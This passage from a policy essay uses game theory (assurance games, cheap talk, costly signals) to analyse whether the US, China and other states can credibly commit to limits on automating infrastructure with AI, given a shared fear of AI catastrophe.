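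But the sceptic gains only 4 by defecting, so the other 19 could keep it in with a payment or penalty worth slightly more than 4. Cutting the rivalry transfer by just over a fifth would also remove its reason to defect. Persuasion could work too, but it would have to convince the sceptic to expect a loss well above the break-even level of 120. A government that expected a loss of 121 would want to keep the limit only if it was 99% sure that all the others would.

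Roussel and colleagues assume that both states in their model expect the same harm from a catastrophe, and leave differing beliefs to future work. Their formulas can still show roughly what would happen if the states' beliefs differed and each knew the other's view. If the two states are equal, the winner takes everything and there is little technological uncertainty, both race when one thinks a catastrophe is as bad as a safe win is good and the other thinks it is five times as bad. If the second state thinks it is ten times as bad, that state pauses while the first races, except in the weakest-link case, where both race.

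A government that misjudges its rival can cause the same race even if the two don't actually disagree. If Trump feared a takeover but talked only about winning, Beijing might conclude that he saw a dilemma, and it might automate in response. American officials would then see China automating and conclude that they had been right to worry about winning.

### Whether official statements count for anything

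Xi might call for human control of AI even if he did not mean it, because China is behind and would benefit if the United States slowed down. Trump might offer joint guardrails because, as KJZZ reports, he was under pressure from technology outages at home. He has also made statements on both sides of the question, which could support almost any view of American intentions.

Game theorists call a message cheap talk if anyone can send it freely and it binds nobody. In an assurance game, a state that expects others to believe its promise of restraint has a reason to keep it. But a state that intends to defect may also want the others to cooperate, so it would make the same promise. For this reason, Robert Aumann questioned in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) whether such promises are reliable.

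In the 20-state example, a state that has decided to automate has a reason to lie about it only if there is rivalry. With a rivalry transfer of 1, it gets 24 if the others hold back and 5 if they don't, so it gains 19 by persuading them that it will keep to the limit. Without rivalry, it gets 5 either way, because its own defection has already created the full danger. Official promises about power grids, which seldom compete across borders, may therefore deserve more trust than promises about ports.

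In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, players usually broke their pledges when they were very unsure where the threshold was, which is another reason not to rely on statements about AI takeover.

Governments give up more by acting than by making statements, but their actions can be just as hard to interpret. Four days before the military understanding became public, the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Both moves fit either a prisoners' dilemma or an assurance game between governments that don't yet trust each other.

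Kydd's answer to this problem is a costly signal, a concession that a trustworthy state would make and an untrustworthy one would not. Suppose one state's concession would persuade the other 19 to keep to the limit, and that everyone would automate without it. For a state that expects a loss of 200, winning the others' trust would raise its payoff from 5 to 40, a gain of 35. The sceptic that expects a loss of 100 would gain 19, by winning their trust and then automating. A concession that lowered a state's payoff by between 19 and 35 would therefore show which kind of state had made it.

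If the payoffs are annual, a state could give up 20 units by keeping to the limit for ten months while the others automated. Neither Washington nor Beijing has offered anything like this. A smaller gesture, such as letting foreign inspectors count the crane operators at one port, would be easier to arrange, but it would sacrifice so little that a government planning to cheat could make it too.
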